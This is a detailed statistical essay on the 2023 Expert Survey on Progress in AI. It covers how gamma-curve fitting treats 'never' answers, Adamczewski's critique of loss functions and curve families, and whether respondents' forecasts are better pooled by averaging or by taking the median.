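Grace and colleagues take ESPAI's headline years from curves fitted to each person's answers, so a "never" answer can change a headline year only by changing the shape of that person's curve. The curves are gamma distributions, which all climb to 100%, so whatever a respondent answers, the fitted curve implies that the machines will arrive eventually.

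### Why fit a curve at all?

Suppose one person says HLMI has a 50% chance of existing in 25 years, and another, who saw the other question format, gives it a 30% chance within 20 years. An analyst can't average these answers directly, because one is a date and the other a probability. With a full curve for each person, the analyst can look up both people's probabilities for the same year.

Adamczewski gives two more reasons for fitting a curve. First, the fixed-years questions stop at 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL. This mismatch began as a mistake in an early round, and the team kept it for consistency. Second, the surveys ran in different years, so "within 20 years" meant 2042 in one and 2043 in the next. For one question in one format and one round, Adamczewski thinks it may be better to look at the raw answers.

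The drawback is that fitting a curve attributes to respondents opinions that they never stated. They entered numbers and never saw the curve that analysts later fitted to those numbers.

### The gamma curve and the fitting procedure

Two positive numbers define a gamma distribution, the shape k and the scale θ. The probability of arrival by time t is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ.

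Γ(k) is the same integral with x running from 0 to infinity. As t grows, the integral approaches Γ(k), so F(t) approaches 1 for every shape and scale. A gamma curve therefore cannot level off below 100% and can only make the arrival later.

The scale θ stretches the curve along the time axis, so doubling it doubles every date. The shape k controls how spread out the dates are. With k = 1, the event has the same chance of happening each year if it hasn't happened already. With k above 1, the curve starts slowly and then rises. With k well below 1, it jumps at the beginning and then rises slowly for an extremely long time.

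ESPAI's procedure has been the same since 2016, when Grace and colleagues introduced it:

1. Write each person's answers as three pairs of a time and a probability, (t₁, p₁), (t₂, p₂) and (t₃, p₃).
2. Pick a trial shape and scale, and compute the curve's probability at each of the three times.
3. Add up the squared differences between the stated and the computed probabilities, Σ (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))².
4. Adjust the shape and scale until this sum stops shrinking.

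The errors in the fit are differences in probability for both question formats, even when the respondent answered in years. AI Impacts describes fitting all 1,714 HLMI responses in 2023 this way.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two points but usually not three. For the earlier example of 10% within 8 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 80, the best gamma curve misses each probability by a few percentage points, which is a decent fit. "Never" answers are harder to fit, and how they are handled depends on which of the 10%, 50% and 90% marks they appear at.

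### "Never" at the 90% mark only

Most people who answered "never" in Müller and Bostrom's survey did so only for the 90% chance, and the same seems true for HLMI in ESPAI, judging by the means. A respondent might answer 10 years for a 10% chance, 40 years for 50%, and "never" for 90%. ESPAI's 2023 cleaning rule changes that "never" to 100,000,000 years.

A gamma curve with a shape of about 1.5 and a scale of about 33 years passes exactly through the first two points. It reaches 100% long before year 100,000,000, so it misses the third point by 10 percentage points, and the sum of squared errors is 0.1² = 0.01.

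The gamma curve with the smallest error matches the two real dates and misses the "never". To stay below 100% for 100 million years, a gamma curve has to be almost flat between year 10 and year 40, so it misses the 10% and 50% answers by nearly 20 points each. The sum of squared errors is then around 0.07.

The fitted curve reaches 90% in about 105 years and 99% in about 190, but the respondent said the chance would never reach 90%. If this person actually believed it would never exceed 70%, the fitted curve is about 30 percentage points too high after 200 years.

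Entering 1,000 years instead of 100,000,000 produces the same curve, because the curve already reaches 100% by year 1,000. This largely explains why Grace and colleagues reported that their results were insensitive to the number they entered. The claim is true for this kind of respondent, but only because the fit effectively discards the "never" answer and extrapolates from the other two. The effect is similar to Müller and Bostrom's dropping of "never" ticks, except that here the respondent stays in the sample and is assigned an opinion they rejected.

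The effect on the headline HLMI forecast is tiny. If about four of the 1,714 people answered this way, as the means suggest, and each of their fitted curves is as much as 50 percentage points too high, the average curve is at most about 0.1 points too high, and only in the distant future.

### "Never" at the 50% and 90% marks

A more skeptical respondent might answer 50 years for a 10% chance and "never" for both 50% and 90%. The three pairs are then 10% at year 50, 50% at year 100,000,000 and 90% at year 100,000,000.

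A curve has only one value in any year, so it can't match both of the last two pairs. The sum of squares is smallest when the curve passes midway between them, at 70%. Two parameters are enough for the curve to pass through 10% at year 50 and 70% at year 100,000,000, with a shape of about 0.13 and a scale of about 2.2 billion years.

A gamma curve with such a small shape parameter is nearly a power law over most of its range, so F(t) is close to 0.1 × (t/50)^0.13. Doubling the time multiplies the probability by only about 1.1, which gives roughly 11% by year 100 and 15% by year 1,000. The curve reaches 50% after about 8 million years and 90% after more than 800 million.

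The next table repeats the fit with other numbers in place of "never". Every curve passes through 10% at year 50.

| Years entered for "never" | Shape | Chance within 1 year | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Years until 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.39 | 2% | 13% | 31% | 3,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.20 | 5% | 11% | 18% | 170,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.13 | 6% | 11% | 15% | 8 million |
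| 10,000,000,000 | 0.10 | 7% | 11% | 14% | 360 million |

Raising the entered number from one million to ten billion barely changes the chance within 100 years, though it moves the curve's 50% year by a factor of about 2,000. The shape depends on the logarithm of the entered number, so multiplying that number by 100 changes the slope only modestly. An average of curves uses this person's probability for each year, not their 50% year, so the very late dates in the last column don't distort the pooled result.

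However, entering 10,000 years for "never" instead of 100 million would roughly double this respondent's chance of HLMI within a millennium, to 31%. This hardly matters for a forecast that runs to 2100, but it would matter for a forecast of the next thousand years if there were many such respondents.

The fit also distorts the first year, though this is less obvious. This respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance within 50 years, and the first-year column shows that the fitted curve puts about 6 of those 10 percentage points in the first year, with nearly 3 of them on the first day. A gamma curve can only stay low for millions of years if its shape parameter is very small, which forces a jump at the start. So entering a later date for "never" lowers the skeptic's fitted probability of HLMI after year 50 but raises it before then, including over the next few years.

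Judging by the means, perhaps one of the 774 FAOL respondents gave this pattern of answers, so it matters little there. In a survey like AI@50, where 41% chose "never", the same method could add a spurious jump at the start of the pooled curve.

### "Never" at every mark, and rows of zeros

If a respondent answers "never" at all three marks, the three points to fit are 10%, 50% and 90%, all at year 100,000,000. The best-fitting curves pass through 50% at that year, which gives a sum of squares of 0.4² + 0 + 0.4² = 0.32. Infinitely many gamma curves do this, because a gamma curve has two parameters and passing through one point sets only one condition on them.

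| Shape | Chance in year 100,000,000 | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.00007% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 44% |

The respondent believes that HLMI has less than a 10% chance of ever arriving. Gamma curves that fit their answers equally well can give them practically no chance of HLMI this century or nearly an even chance. The software stops at the first of these curves it reaches, so the result depends on the shape and scale at which it starts searching.

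Based on the estimate from the means, only about two FAOL respondents and no HLMI respondents typed "never" three times. Rows of zeros are much more common, making up roughly 15% or more of the fixed-years answers for FAOL.

For a row of zeros there is no best gamma curve, even in principle. A gamma curve is above zero at every time after the start, so the sum of squares can get closer and closer to zero but never reach it. Consider two candidates:

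- A curve with a shape of 20 that reaches 50% in year 150 gives a 0.002% chance by year 50, and a 91% chance by year 200.
- A curve with a shape of 1 that reaches 50% in year 1,000,000 gives a 0.003% chance by year 50, and a 0.01% chance by year 200.

Both curves match the three zeros almost perfectly. A fitting routine stops when further changes no longer noticeably reduce the error, so it could return either one. If it starts from a curve with early dates, it will probably push the dates back only until the probability at year 50 is negligible. The fit then gives a person who meant "never" a date not far beyond the last year in the question.

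### Adamczewski's criticisms of the fits

Even without "never" answers, some of the gamma fits are poor. Adamczewski compared the original curves with the answers behind them, taking his examples from the fixed-probabilities format, and found the median fit acceptable. But in roughly the worst 15% of cases, the curve passed almost exactly through the 50% point and either the 10% or the 90% point, and far from the remaining one. The respondent with "never" at the 90% mark is an extreme case of the same pattern.

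In one of his examples, a respondent put the chance at 90% by year 150, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The two look close on a graph, but 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the fitted value means odds of about 7,000 to 1, 777 times as high. Another curve, around the 84th percentile when ranked from best to worst, was off by a factor of 13 at the 10% mark.

He blames the sum of squares, which counts a gap of 10 points the same wherever it occurs. He recommends log loss instead, also known as cross-entropy:

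L = −Σ [pᵢ log F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − F(tᵢ))]

Log loss and the sum of squares are both smallest when F(tᵢ) = pᵢ, but log loss rises steeply when a curve approaches 0% or 100% and the respondent's answer doesn't. For example, a curve that gives 60% where a respondent said 50% has almost the same squared error, about 0.01, as one that gives 99.98% where a respondent said 90%. The log loss, measured from its lowest possible value, is about 26 times as large for the second curve.

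Which measure is better depends on the purpose. If the aim is to represent one person's beliefs faithfully, Adamczewski has a strong case, because a person who leaves a 10% chance of no arrival by year 150 differs a great deal from one who leaves a chance of 1 in 7,000. But ESPAI's final product is an average of probabilities, and there a 10-point error moves the result by the same amount whether it lies between 50% and 60% or between 90% and 100%. For that purpose squared error is a reasonable choice. (His examples also make the problem look somewhat worse than a neutral selection would, because he used log loss to rank the fits from best to worst.)

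### A better loss function can make "never" worse

Log loss has an awkward consequence for "never" answers that Adamczewski doesn't discuss. For the respondent who said 10 years, 40 years and "never", the curve that matches the first two answers is at 100% by year 100,000,000, where the respondent's stated probability is 90%. The term log(1 − F) is then the logarithm of zero, or of a number too small for the software to distinguish from zero, and the loss is practically infinite. Minimizing log loss therefore produces a curve that is still below 100% at 100 million years, but that matches the 10-year and 40-year answers less closely.

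The code offers a third option, the squared error in years, which compares the dates at which the curve reaches 10%, 50% and 90% with the respondent's dates. A 1% error in the 100-million-year date is then an error of a million years, which outweighs all the other errors.

| Loss function | Chance within 10 years | Within 40 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent's answers | 10% | 50% | at least 50%, below 90% |
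| Squared error in probabilities | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Log loss | about 28% | about 31% | about 39% |
| Squared error in years | about 47% | 50% | about 57% |

(The fits in this table are calculations for the best gamma curve under each rule, with 100,000,000 entered for "never".)

None of the three curves describes this person. Squared error in probabilities, which Grace and colleagues used, gets the next 40 years right but the far future wrong. Log loss moves the person's 50% year from 40 years away to tens of thousands of years away and nearly triples their chance of HLMI within a decade. Squared error in years nearly quintuples that chance. For "never" answers, squared error in probabilities, which Adamczewski criticizes, does the least to distort the part of the curve people are likely to quote. Switching to log loss would require coding "never" differently.

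### Other families of curves

A different family of curves might avoid these compromises. Adamczewski complains that the earlier papers never justified the gamma distribution, but he knows of no strong argument for any other family either. He tried the Weibull distribution, whose cumulative curve is F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/θ)^k), and the generalized gamma, which adds a third parameter. After a lot of experimenting, he concluded, without proof, that the generalized gamma can't match every possible set of three points, even though it has three parameters.

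He prefers what he calls flexible distributions, which use interpolation to draw a smooth curve exactly through all the points. The method is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves. For the respondent who answered 10 years, 40 years and "never", such a curve would reach 10% in year 10, 50% in year 40 and 90% in year 100,000,000, which is much closer to what the person said. Its height in year 200 depends on the interpolation, since the answers only require a value between 50% and 90%.

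Exact interpolation either fails or leaves part of the curve undetermined for the other patterns. A respondent with "never" at both 50% and 90% has two different probabilities in the same year. No continuous curve passes through both, so someone has to alter the answers before fitting, perhaps by moving one date slightly. A row of zeros can be matched exactly only by a curve that stays at zero until year 50 and then rises at a rate the answers don't determine.

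The introductory page of *espai*, Adamczewski's public code (published under the username tadamcz), lists the gamma, the Weibull, the generalized gamma and two interpolated families as settings. It doesn't explain how the program handles rows of zeros, entries of 100 million years or the starting values of the search. These details matter because AI Impacts plans to use the code for later rounds of the survey. In *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts invites anyone to run their own analyses with the code. A useful one would be to refit the zeros from several starting points and see how far the pooled curve moves.

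All of these families share the gamma's main limitation, which is that they leave no probability for "never". A Weibull curve eventually rises to 100%, as does any ordinary probability distribution over dates, however flexible. Keeping some probability for "never" requires a curve that levels off below 100%, and the descriptions of the listed settings don't mention one.

### How much does the choice of curve move the pooled year?

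According to Adamczewski, fitting a gamma curve to each respondent does very little to "never". Replacing the sum of squares with log loss had hardly any effect on the pooled curve, and replacing the gamma with flexible distributions had only slightly more. He ran many variations, and none changed the result dramatically. He found this a little surprising and says he doesn't fully understand it, though he suggests that most of the gamma fits were good enough for the bad ones not to matter.

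Simple arithmetic supports him. A fitted curve can overshoot someone's 90% point by at most 10 points, and undershoot their 10% point by at most 10 points, because it can't go above 100% or below 0%. If 15% of respondents have errors of that size, all in the same direction, the pooled curve moves by 1.5 points. In practice, some errors will be upward and others downward. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original method, the pooled HLMI curve rises from 20% in 2031 to 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, so even the full 1.5 points would shift the 50% year by only about one to three years.

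The HLMI result is also about the same without fitted curves. In the fixed-years format, the answers averaged 34.7% for year 20 and 54.6% for year 40. A straight line between these averages crosses 50% in about year 35. Grace and colleagues got 34 years for the same group using gamma curves. Respondents gave answers for years on both sides of the 50% year, so the choice of curve family has little effect on it.

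For FAOL, by contrast, the average answer was only about 25% for the last year in the fixed-years question, year 50 (2073). The published 50% year is 2116, so for the half of respondents who were asked that question, everything between 2073 and 2116 is extrapolation. The other half gave dates for a 50% and a 90% chance, which provides some support for the pooled curve in later years, but they were also more optimistic, with a median answer of 70 years for a 50% chance.

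The rows of zeros make this worse. If at least 15% of the fixed-years half answered 0% for year 50, that is about 58 people, or 7.5% of all FAOL respondents. Their fitted curves could be anywhere between 0% and 100% by 2116 without contradicting their answers, so they could change the pooled curve by up to 7.5 points. Adamczewski's reconstruction of the FAOL curve rises about half a point per year between 2051 and 2110, then only about four points per century on average, reaching 80% in 2843. If the published curve included all 7.5 points, removing them would delay the 50% year by at least 15 years and possibly by more than a century.

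The extreme case is unlikely because every one of those curves would have to rise to 100% within a few decades of year 50. Adamczewski's comparisons are also some evidence against it. If these people's curves were largely arbitrary, different families and loss functions would probably produce different curves, and the pooled FAOL curve would vary considerably. But programs that start their search in similar places can also produce similar arbitrary curves, so agreement between them doesn't prove that the answers support the result.

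His finding is therefore reassuring about the range in which people answered questions, but it is much weaker evidence about the far tail. Replacing one curve that climbs to 100% with another doesn't show what would happen if some people's curves levelled off at 60%, or stayed at zero. Putting an 80% chance of FAOL at 2843 means extrapolating 770 years past the last year that anyone in the fixed-years format was asked about. That date exists only because every fitted curve has to reach 100% eventually.

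## Should the individual curves be averaged, or their median taken?

Once every respondent has a cumulative curve, an analyst must combine hundreds of curves into one. Adamczewski found that the family of curves makes little difference to the combined result, but he rates the numerical effect of choosing between averages and medians as "high". He uses the median, and rates his confidence that this is an improvement as "very low".

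### Four pooling rules and one firm "never"

On a graph with years along the bottom and probabilities up the side, an analyst can combine curves in two directions. The vertical way is to pick a year and combine the probabilities that people give for it. The horizontal way is to pick a probability and combine the years in which people's curves reach it. Let Fᵢ(t) be person i's probability of arrival by year t, and let Tᵢ(p) be the first year in which that person's curve reaches probability p. With n people, the main rules are:

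- The average curve gives each year the mean of the probabilities, (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(t). Statisticians call this the linear opinion pool, and Grace and colleagues use it for ESPAI's headline years.
- The median curve gives each year the middle probability.
- Averaging years gives each probability the mean of the dates, (1/n) Σ Tᵢ(p).
- The geometric mean of odds turns each probability into odds, Fᵢ/(1 − Fᵢ), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and turns the result back into a probability.

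An example from Adamczewski shows the purpose of taking the geometric mean of odds. Suppose one pair of people gives probabilities of 1% and 10%, and another pair gives 0.1% and 10%. The averages are 5.5% and 5.05%, so making the lower answer ten times smaller hardly changes the result. The geometric mean of odds, converted back to a probability, falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

Suppose a share s of the respondents firmly answer "never", which means 0% for every year. The average curve is then everyone else's average multiplied by 1 − s. If all the other curves climb to 100%, the average curve levels off at 1 − s. It reaches 50% in the year when the others average 0.5/(1 − s), the same expression that gave the position of the median answer among the dates. The others have to average 56% if 10% of respondents answer "never", and 85% if 41% do, as in the AI@50 poll.

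Each "never" adds one person at the bottom of the list, which moves the median curve down by half a rank. A single "never" makes the average of the years infinite at every probability. It also makes the geometric mean of odds zero in every year, because one of the odds being multiplied is zero.

### The panel of five as curves

Four of the five panelists gave 50% years of 10, 20, 30 and 60, and the fifth answered "never". Each answer fixes only one point on a curve, so drawing the whole curve requires an assumption. A simple one is F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the person's 50% year. Under this assumption, the chance that HLMI hasn't arrived halves every m years, so the first panelist's curve reaches 50% by year 10, 75% by year 20 and 87.5% by year 30. The fifth panelist's curve stays at zero.

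This table gives the number of years until each pooled curve reaches 20%, 50% and 80%.

| Pooling rule | 20%, "never" left out | 50%, "never" left out | 80%, "never" left out | 20%, "never" included | 50%, "never" included | 80%, "never" included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average curve | 7 | 23 | 66 | 9 | 35 | not reached |
| Median curve | 8 | 24 or 25 | 58 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| Averaged years | 10 | 30 | 70 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
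| Geometric mean of odds | 8 | 23 | 50 | not reached | not reached | not reached |

With the fifth panelist included, the average curve reaches 50% in 35 years instead of 23. In year 35 the other four average 62.5%, and four fifths of that is 50%. The curve then flattens out and never passes 80%.

The median curve with "never" included is just the third panelist's curve, because these curves never cross. It reaches 50% after 30 years and 80% after about 70, and it goes on to 100%. If the fifth panelist had said 61 years instead of "never", the median curve would be exactly the same. (The averaged years without "never" also match the third panelist's curve, but only because 10, 20, 30 and 60 happen to have a mean of 30.)

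Someone who gives HLMI a 45% chance of ever arriving can also answer "never" at the 50% mark. Suppose the fifth panelist's curve has the same shape as the third's but 45% of the height. The average curve then reaches 50% after 29 years instead of 35, and its ceiling rises from 80% to 89%. The median curve doesn't change, because the fifth panelist is still the most doubtful of the five in every year.

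To use the geometric mean of odds, an analyst first has to limit the extremes. Adamczewski tried winsorizing, which means replacing every value beyond some limit with the limit itself. With limits of 10% and 90%, the full panel's combined forecast reaches 50% after about 32 years. With limits of 1% and 99% it takes 45 years, and with 0.1% and 99.9% it takes 58. Each tenfold change in the limit adds 13 years, so the result depends on the chosen limit, just as the mean depended on the stand-in number. Adamczewski considers the choice of limit too subjective for a headline result.

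In his experiment, the average curve for both HLMI and FAOL roughly matches the geometric mean of odds with limits of 10% and 90%. He finds those limits extreme because the survey asks people for the years by which they see a 10% and a 90% chance, and it would be odd to then distrust anything beyond those probabilities.

Without limits, the rule fails on the ESPAI data, and not only because of "never" answers. In nearly every year, many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and many respondents typed exactly those values. A single 100% makes the pooled odds infinite, or undefined if another value is 0%. Computers also store numbers near zero more precisely than numbers near one. They round 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1 but don't round 10⁻¹⁸ to 0, so an extreme optimist can push the result to 100% when an equally extreme doubter can't push it to 0%.

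The geometric mean of years, which is the nth root of the product of the n answers, doesn't solve the problem either, because it still depends on the number substituted for "never". At the 50% mark, the panel's geometric mean is 24 years without the fifth member, 51 years if 1,000 years replaces that member's "never", and 514 years if ESPAI's 100 million years replaces it.

### Why both medians give the same curve

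An analyst could take medians vertically, across the probabilities for each year, or horizontally, across the dates for each probability. Adamczewski prefers the median "merely because" both directions give the same curve. He thinks this is probably a theorem, but he hasn't tried to prove it or look for a proof. Hora, Fransen and colleagues (2013) had already shown in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* that the two are equivalent "under certain conditions".

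The argument for an odd number of people also covers "never" answers. Let the number of people be n = 2k − 1, so that the median is the kth value from either end. For the panel of five, k = 3. Let t be any year and p any probability above zero.

1. The median of the probabilities for year t is at least p exactly when k or more people give year t a probability of at least p.
2. A person gives year t a probability of at least p exactly when their curve has reached p by then, so that Tᵢ(p) ≤ t. This is true because a cumulative curve never falls.
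3. The median of the dates Tᵢ(p) is t or earlier exactly when k or more people have Tᵢ(p) ≤ t.

The conditions in steps 1 and 3 are therefore equivalent, so the vertical median has reached p by year t exactly when the horizontal median has. Since this holds for any t and p, the two curves are the same.

Infinite dates need no special treatment. If someone's curve never reaches p, then Tᵢ(p) is infinite, so it is later than every t, and the curve is below p at every t. Step 2 still holds because both of its conditions fail together. If k or more people's curves never reach p, the median date is infinite and the median probability never reaches p.

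Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, state the same result for panels with an odd number of respondents and extend it to medians taken along a slanted line. When they discuss horizontal pooling, they assume curves that always rise, because on a flat stretch many years share one probability and it isn't clear which year to use. That assumption would exclude every respondent whose curve levels off below 100%. The proof above avoids the ambiguity by using the first year in which the curve reaches p.

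The equivalence can fail with an even number of people, because analysts then usually average the two middle values, and averaging probabilities isn't the same as averaging dates. The table therefore has two entries for the panel without its fifth member. The vertical median reaches 50% after 24.3 years, and the horizontal median after 25.

"Never" answers can make the gap much larger. Suppose a panel has two members. One has a 50% year 30 years away, and the other gives 0% for every year. The vertical median is half of the first person's curve, so it never exceeds 50%, while the horizontal median is infinite at every probability. This is a counterexample of the kind Adamczewski asked for, though in a survey with hundreds of respondents the two middle values are usually so close that nobody would notice the gap. Taking the higher of the two middle probabilities and the earlier of the two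 middle dates restores the equivalence, because the proof then works with k = n/2.

### Adamczewski's comparison for 2023

Adamczewski sets his preferred curve for the 2023 survey beside his reconstruction of the original ones.

| Milestone | Fitted curves | Pooling | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | gamma | average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | gamma | average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
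| HLMI and FAOL merged | flexible | median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Grace and colleagues' published 50% year for FAOL is 2116, six years later than in the reconstruction. Other writers repeat the published numbers. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites 2116 for FAOL and says the survey "puts the median at 2047" for HLMI. That is the year the average curve crosses 50%, not the middle researcher's answer.

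The 50% year is 26 years later in the last row than in the first, but this difference can't be attributed to medians alone because the last row also merges two milestones. Adamczewski regards HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question, so he pooled the answers to both. More people had answered about HLMI, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give the two milestones equal weight. He also replaced the gamma curves with his flexible ones, though that had little effect.

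A simple calculation can separate the effect of merging the groups from the effect of taking the median. Averaging probabilities across two equally weighted groups gives the average of their pooled curves, so the first two rows can be used to estimate an average curve for the merged group. The figures below use straight lines between the points in those rows, starting from 0% in 2023. The true curves bend between the points, so errors of a few percentage points are likely.

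| Year | HLMI, average | FAOL, average | Merged, average | Merged, median (Adamczewski) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2048 | 50% | 18% | 34% | 20% |
| 2073 | 62% | 31% | 47% | 50% |
| 2103 | 77% | 46% | 62% | 80% |

The two merged curves nearly agree in 2073, so most of the delay from 2047 to 2073 comes from adding the more pessimistic FAOL answers, and very little from taking the median. A footnote in Adamczewski's report also suggests this. When he kept the milestones separate and used his own settings, the 50% years were very similar to the published 2047 and 2116.

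Taking the median instead of the average changes the ends of the curve, lowering the probability for 2048 by about 14 percentage points and raising it for 2103 by about 18. The merged curve reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either separate average curve does. Merging alone could not produce a date earlier than both.

### Why the median curve starts lower and finishes higher

Adamczewski found that the median curve is below the average curve at first and above it later. This was true for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations he plotted (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher).

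The average and median differ because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. For early years, most people answer near 0%, so a few optimists can raise the average without moving the median, and nobody can answer low enough to offset them. For years in the distant future, most people answer near 100%, so the only answers far from the majority are low ones, which pull the average down. The raw answers from people who supplied percentages show the effect in the early years.

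| Milestone | Years ahead | Average answer | Median answer | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAOL | 10 | 6% | 0% | 10% |
| FAOL | 20 | 12% | 2% | 30% |
| FAOL | 50 | 25% | 10% | 60% |
| HLMI | 10 | 18% | 10% | 50% |
| HLMI | 20 | 35% | 30% | 75% |
| HLMI | 40 | 55% | 50% | 95% |

The average answer for FAOL within 20 years is 12%, six times the median. At least 15% of these respondents answered 30% or more, and their answers contribute at least 4.5 percentage points to that average.

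The raw answers also show the reversal for a milestone that people expect sooner. Half of the respondents gave at least a 90% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job within 50 years, and more than a quarter gave 100%. The long tail of that distribution consists of respondents who gave lower probabilities.

FAOL reaches that point only on the fitted curves. Adamczewski plotted the distribution of respondents' curves in selected years. In 2040 and 2060, a large majority are very low and a few are high. By 2080 and 2100, they form two big clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. By 2200 the median is above the average, and in 2500 most curves are close to 100% while a sizable group remains far below. The fixed-years question stopped at 2073, so the size of the clusters after that year depends heavily on how the gamma fit treated people who answered with all zeros.

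The panel of five shows the same pattern. After 5 years the average curve is at 12% and the median curve at 11%. The median overtakes the average after about 18 years, when both are at 34%, and after 100 years the average is at 71% and the median at 90%. Without the fifth panelist, the curves cross after 33 years, at 61%. A firm "never" lowers the average at every date, so the median overtakes it sooner.

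### Minority doubt against resistance to extremes

The main argument for averaging is that it treats each respondent as someone who might be right. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends averaging the probabilities rather than taking the geometric mean of the odds. It gives the example of an outsider who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the outsider's probability is half of 10% plus half of 1%, or 5.5%. Similarly, an outsider who thinks each member of the panel of five is equally likely to be right should give HLMI at most an 80% chance of ever arriving, which is the ceiling of the average curve.

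The median curve has no such ceiling. It still climbs to 100% whether 10% or 49% of a group firmly answer "never", as long as everyone else's curves do, and only the timing changes. If the share rises from 49% to 51%, the median curve drops to 0% for every year, while the average curve's ceiling moves from 51% to 49%. A median can therefore hide the views of almost half the respondents, whether or not they answered "never".

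However, averaging preserves only the doubt in the individual curves, and ESPAI's gamma curves all end at 100%. Averaging preserves more doubt when an analyst uses the raw percentages. At least 15% of the FAOL respondents gave 0% even for year 50, and leaving them out would raise the average for that year from 25% to 29%.

The case for the median is that some extreme answers deserve little weight. People misread questions, type 100% when they mean "very likely", or answer in protest. In the discussion under Grilo's *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (2025), a post about Adamczewski's results, one reader noticed that at least a quarter of the respondents are at 100% by 2103 and doubted that they were experts. Grilo agreed that 100% was too high and blamed overconfidence. If these respondents were all at 85% instead, the average would be lower but the median would be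 the same.

But nobody asked the respondents about 2103. If a person gave HLMI a 90% chance within 40 years, the curve fitted to their answers keeps climbing after that and can be near 100% by 2103. Some of the certainty that Grilo's readers objected to may therefore come from the curve fitting.

A single extreme answer also distorts an average of probabilities much less than an average of years. The 2023 curve used HLMI answers from 1,714 respondents, so any one of them can move the average probability for a given year by at most 0.06 percentage points. A group of respondents who share a mistake can still distort the average, and the median resists their influence only if they make up well under half the sample.

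When opinion is polarized, the median is less stable than the average. Suppose 51 of 101 people say 5% and the other 50 say 95%. The median is 5%. If one person changes from 5% to 95%, the median jumps to 95%, while the average rises by less than one point. The FAOL curves for 2080 and 2100 are close to this situation because they form two clusters. One "never" shifts the median by only half a rank, which is tiny in a large survey, but where few respondents hold a middling view, a modest number of such shifts could move the median curve a long way.

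By the first step of the proof, a median curve at 80% in 2103 means that half of the pooled curves are at 80% or higher by then. The average curve has no similarly plain interpretation, and it may not resemble anyone's opinion.

Adamczewski shades the area between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the individual curves, which shows far more of the disagreement than a single line does. The shaded band runs from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. It still leaves out the most doubtful quarter, so it could exclude every "never" answer in a group where 16.5% gave one, as at the 90% mark in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

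Averaging years is the weakest option for timelines even when nobody says "never". Suppose one expert is sure of 2030 and another is sure of 2090. Averaging their years makes 2060 certain, a date both reject. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance of 2030 and a 50% chance of 2090.

These rules assume different reasons for disagreement. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* explains that averaging probabilities preserves the differences between forecasts, while averaging the values at each probability cancels them out as if they were sampling error. Cancelling them makes sense if respondents are all estimating roughly the same thing with some noise. But a firm "never" usually expresses a different view of what machines can do, not a noisy version of "2060", so it favors averaging probabilities. Protest answers and misreadings are exceptions because they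 are noise.

### What tests on checkable forecasts have found

Nobody can yet score the ESPAI curves against an arrival date, but researchers have compared the pooling rules for calibration and sharpness, using economic and medical forecasts whose outcomes are known. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and a forecast is sharp if it concentrates its probability on a narrow range.

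If every forecaster already states the right amount of uncertainty, averaging their probabilities adds their disagreement on top and makes the pooled curve too wide. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proved that the two kinds of average have the same mean but that averaging quantiles (here, years) always gives the lower variance. They also found that averaging quantiles did better on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. For the four dated panelists, both pooled curves have a mean of 43 years, but the standard deviation is 58 years when probabilities are averaged and 43 when years are. With a "never" in the panel, both means are infinite, so the two curves can't be compared this way.

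Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, reached the opposite conclusion from 49 studies in which 530 experts also answered 580 questions with known answers. He tested whether the true values fell inside the pooled forecasts as often as they should. At the 5% level, he rejected the accuracy of averaged quantiles in 28 studies and that of averaged probabilities in only 2. Just 26% of the experts passed the same test individually. Cooke also points out that the uncertainty in an averaged-quantile forecast doesn't depend on how far apart the experts' forecasts are.

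The two results are consistent if the best rule depends on how well calibrated the individual forecasts are. Averaging probabilities from well-calibrated forecasters produces a combined forecast that is too cautious. If the forecasters are overconfident, averaging partly corrects for this, because their disagreement reflects uncertainty that their individual forecasts left out.

Taylor and Meng scored 74 weeks of forecasts of Covid deaths for the United States as a whole, the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Averaging quantiles was about 5% more accurate than averaging probabilities for the whole country but about 5% less accurate over all 52 series. Across those 52, the median was about 2% more accurate than averaging probabilities. The best rule, nearly 3% more accurate, removed the forecasts with the highest and lowest means and averaged the probabilities of the rest. In Taylor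 and Meng's tests on economic forecasts, averaging quantiles did better for only one of five series, American inflation, which weakens the earlier study's support for averaging quantiles.

They propose averaging along a slanted line between the vertical and the horizontal, which performed about as well as the median on the Covid data. They didn't consider respondents who say "never", but the method would be able to handle them. Even if a curve stays at zero forever, a slanted line meets it at a finite date, so the pooled dates would stay finite. The ceiling would be the same as for the average curve.

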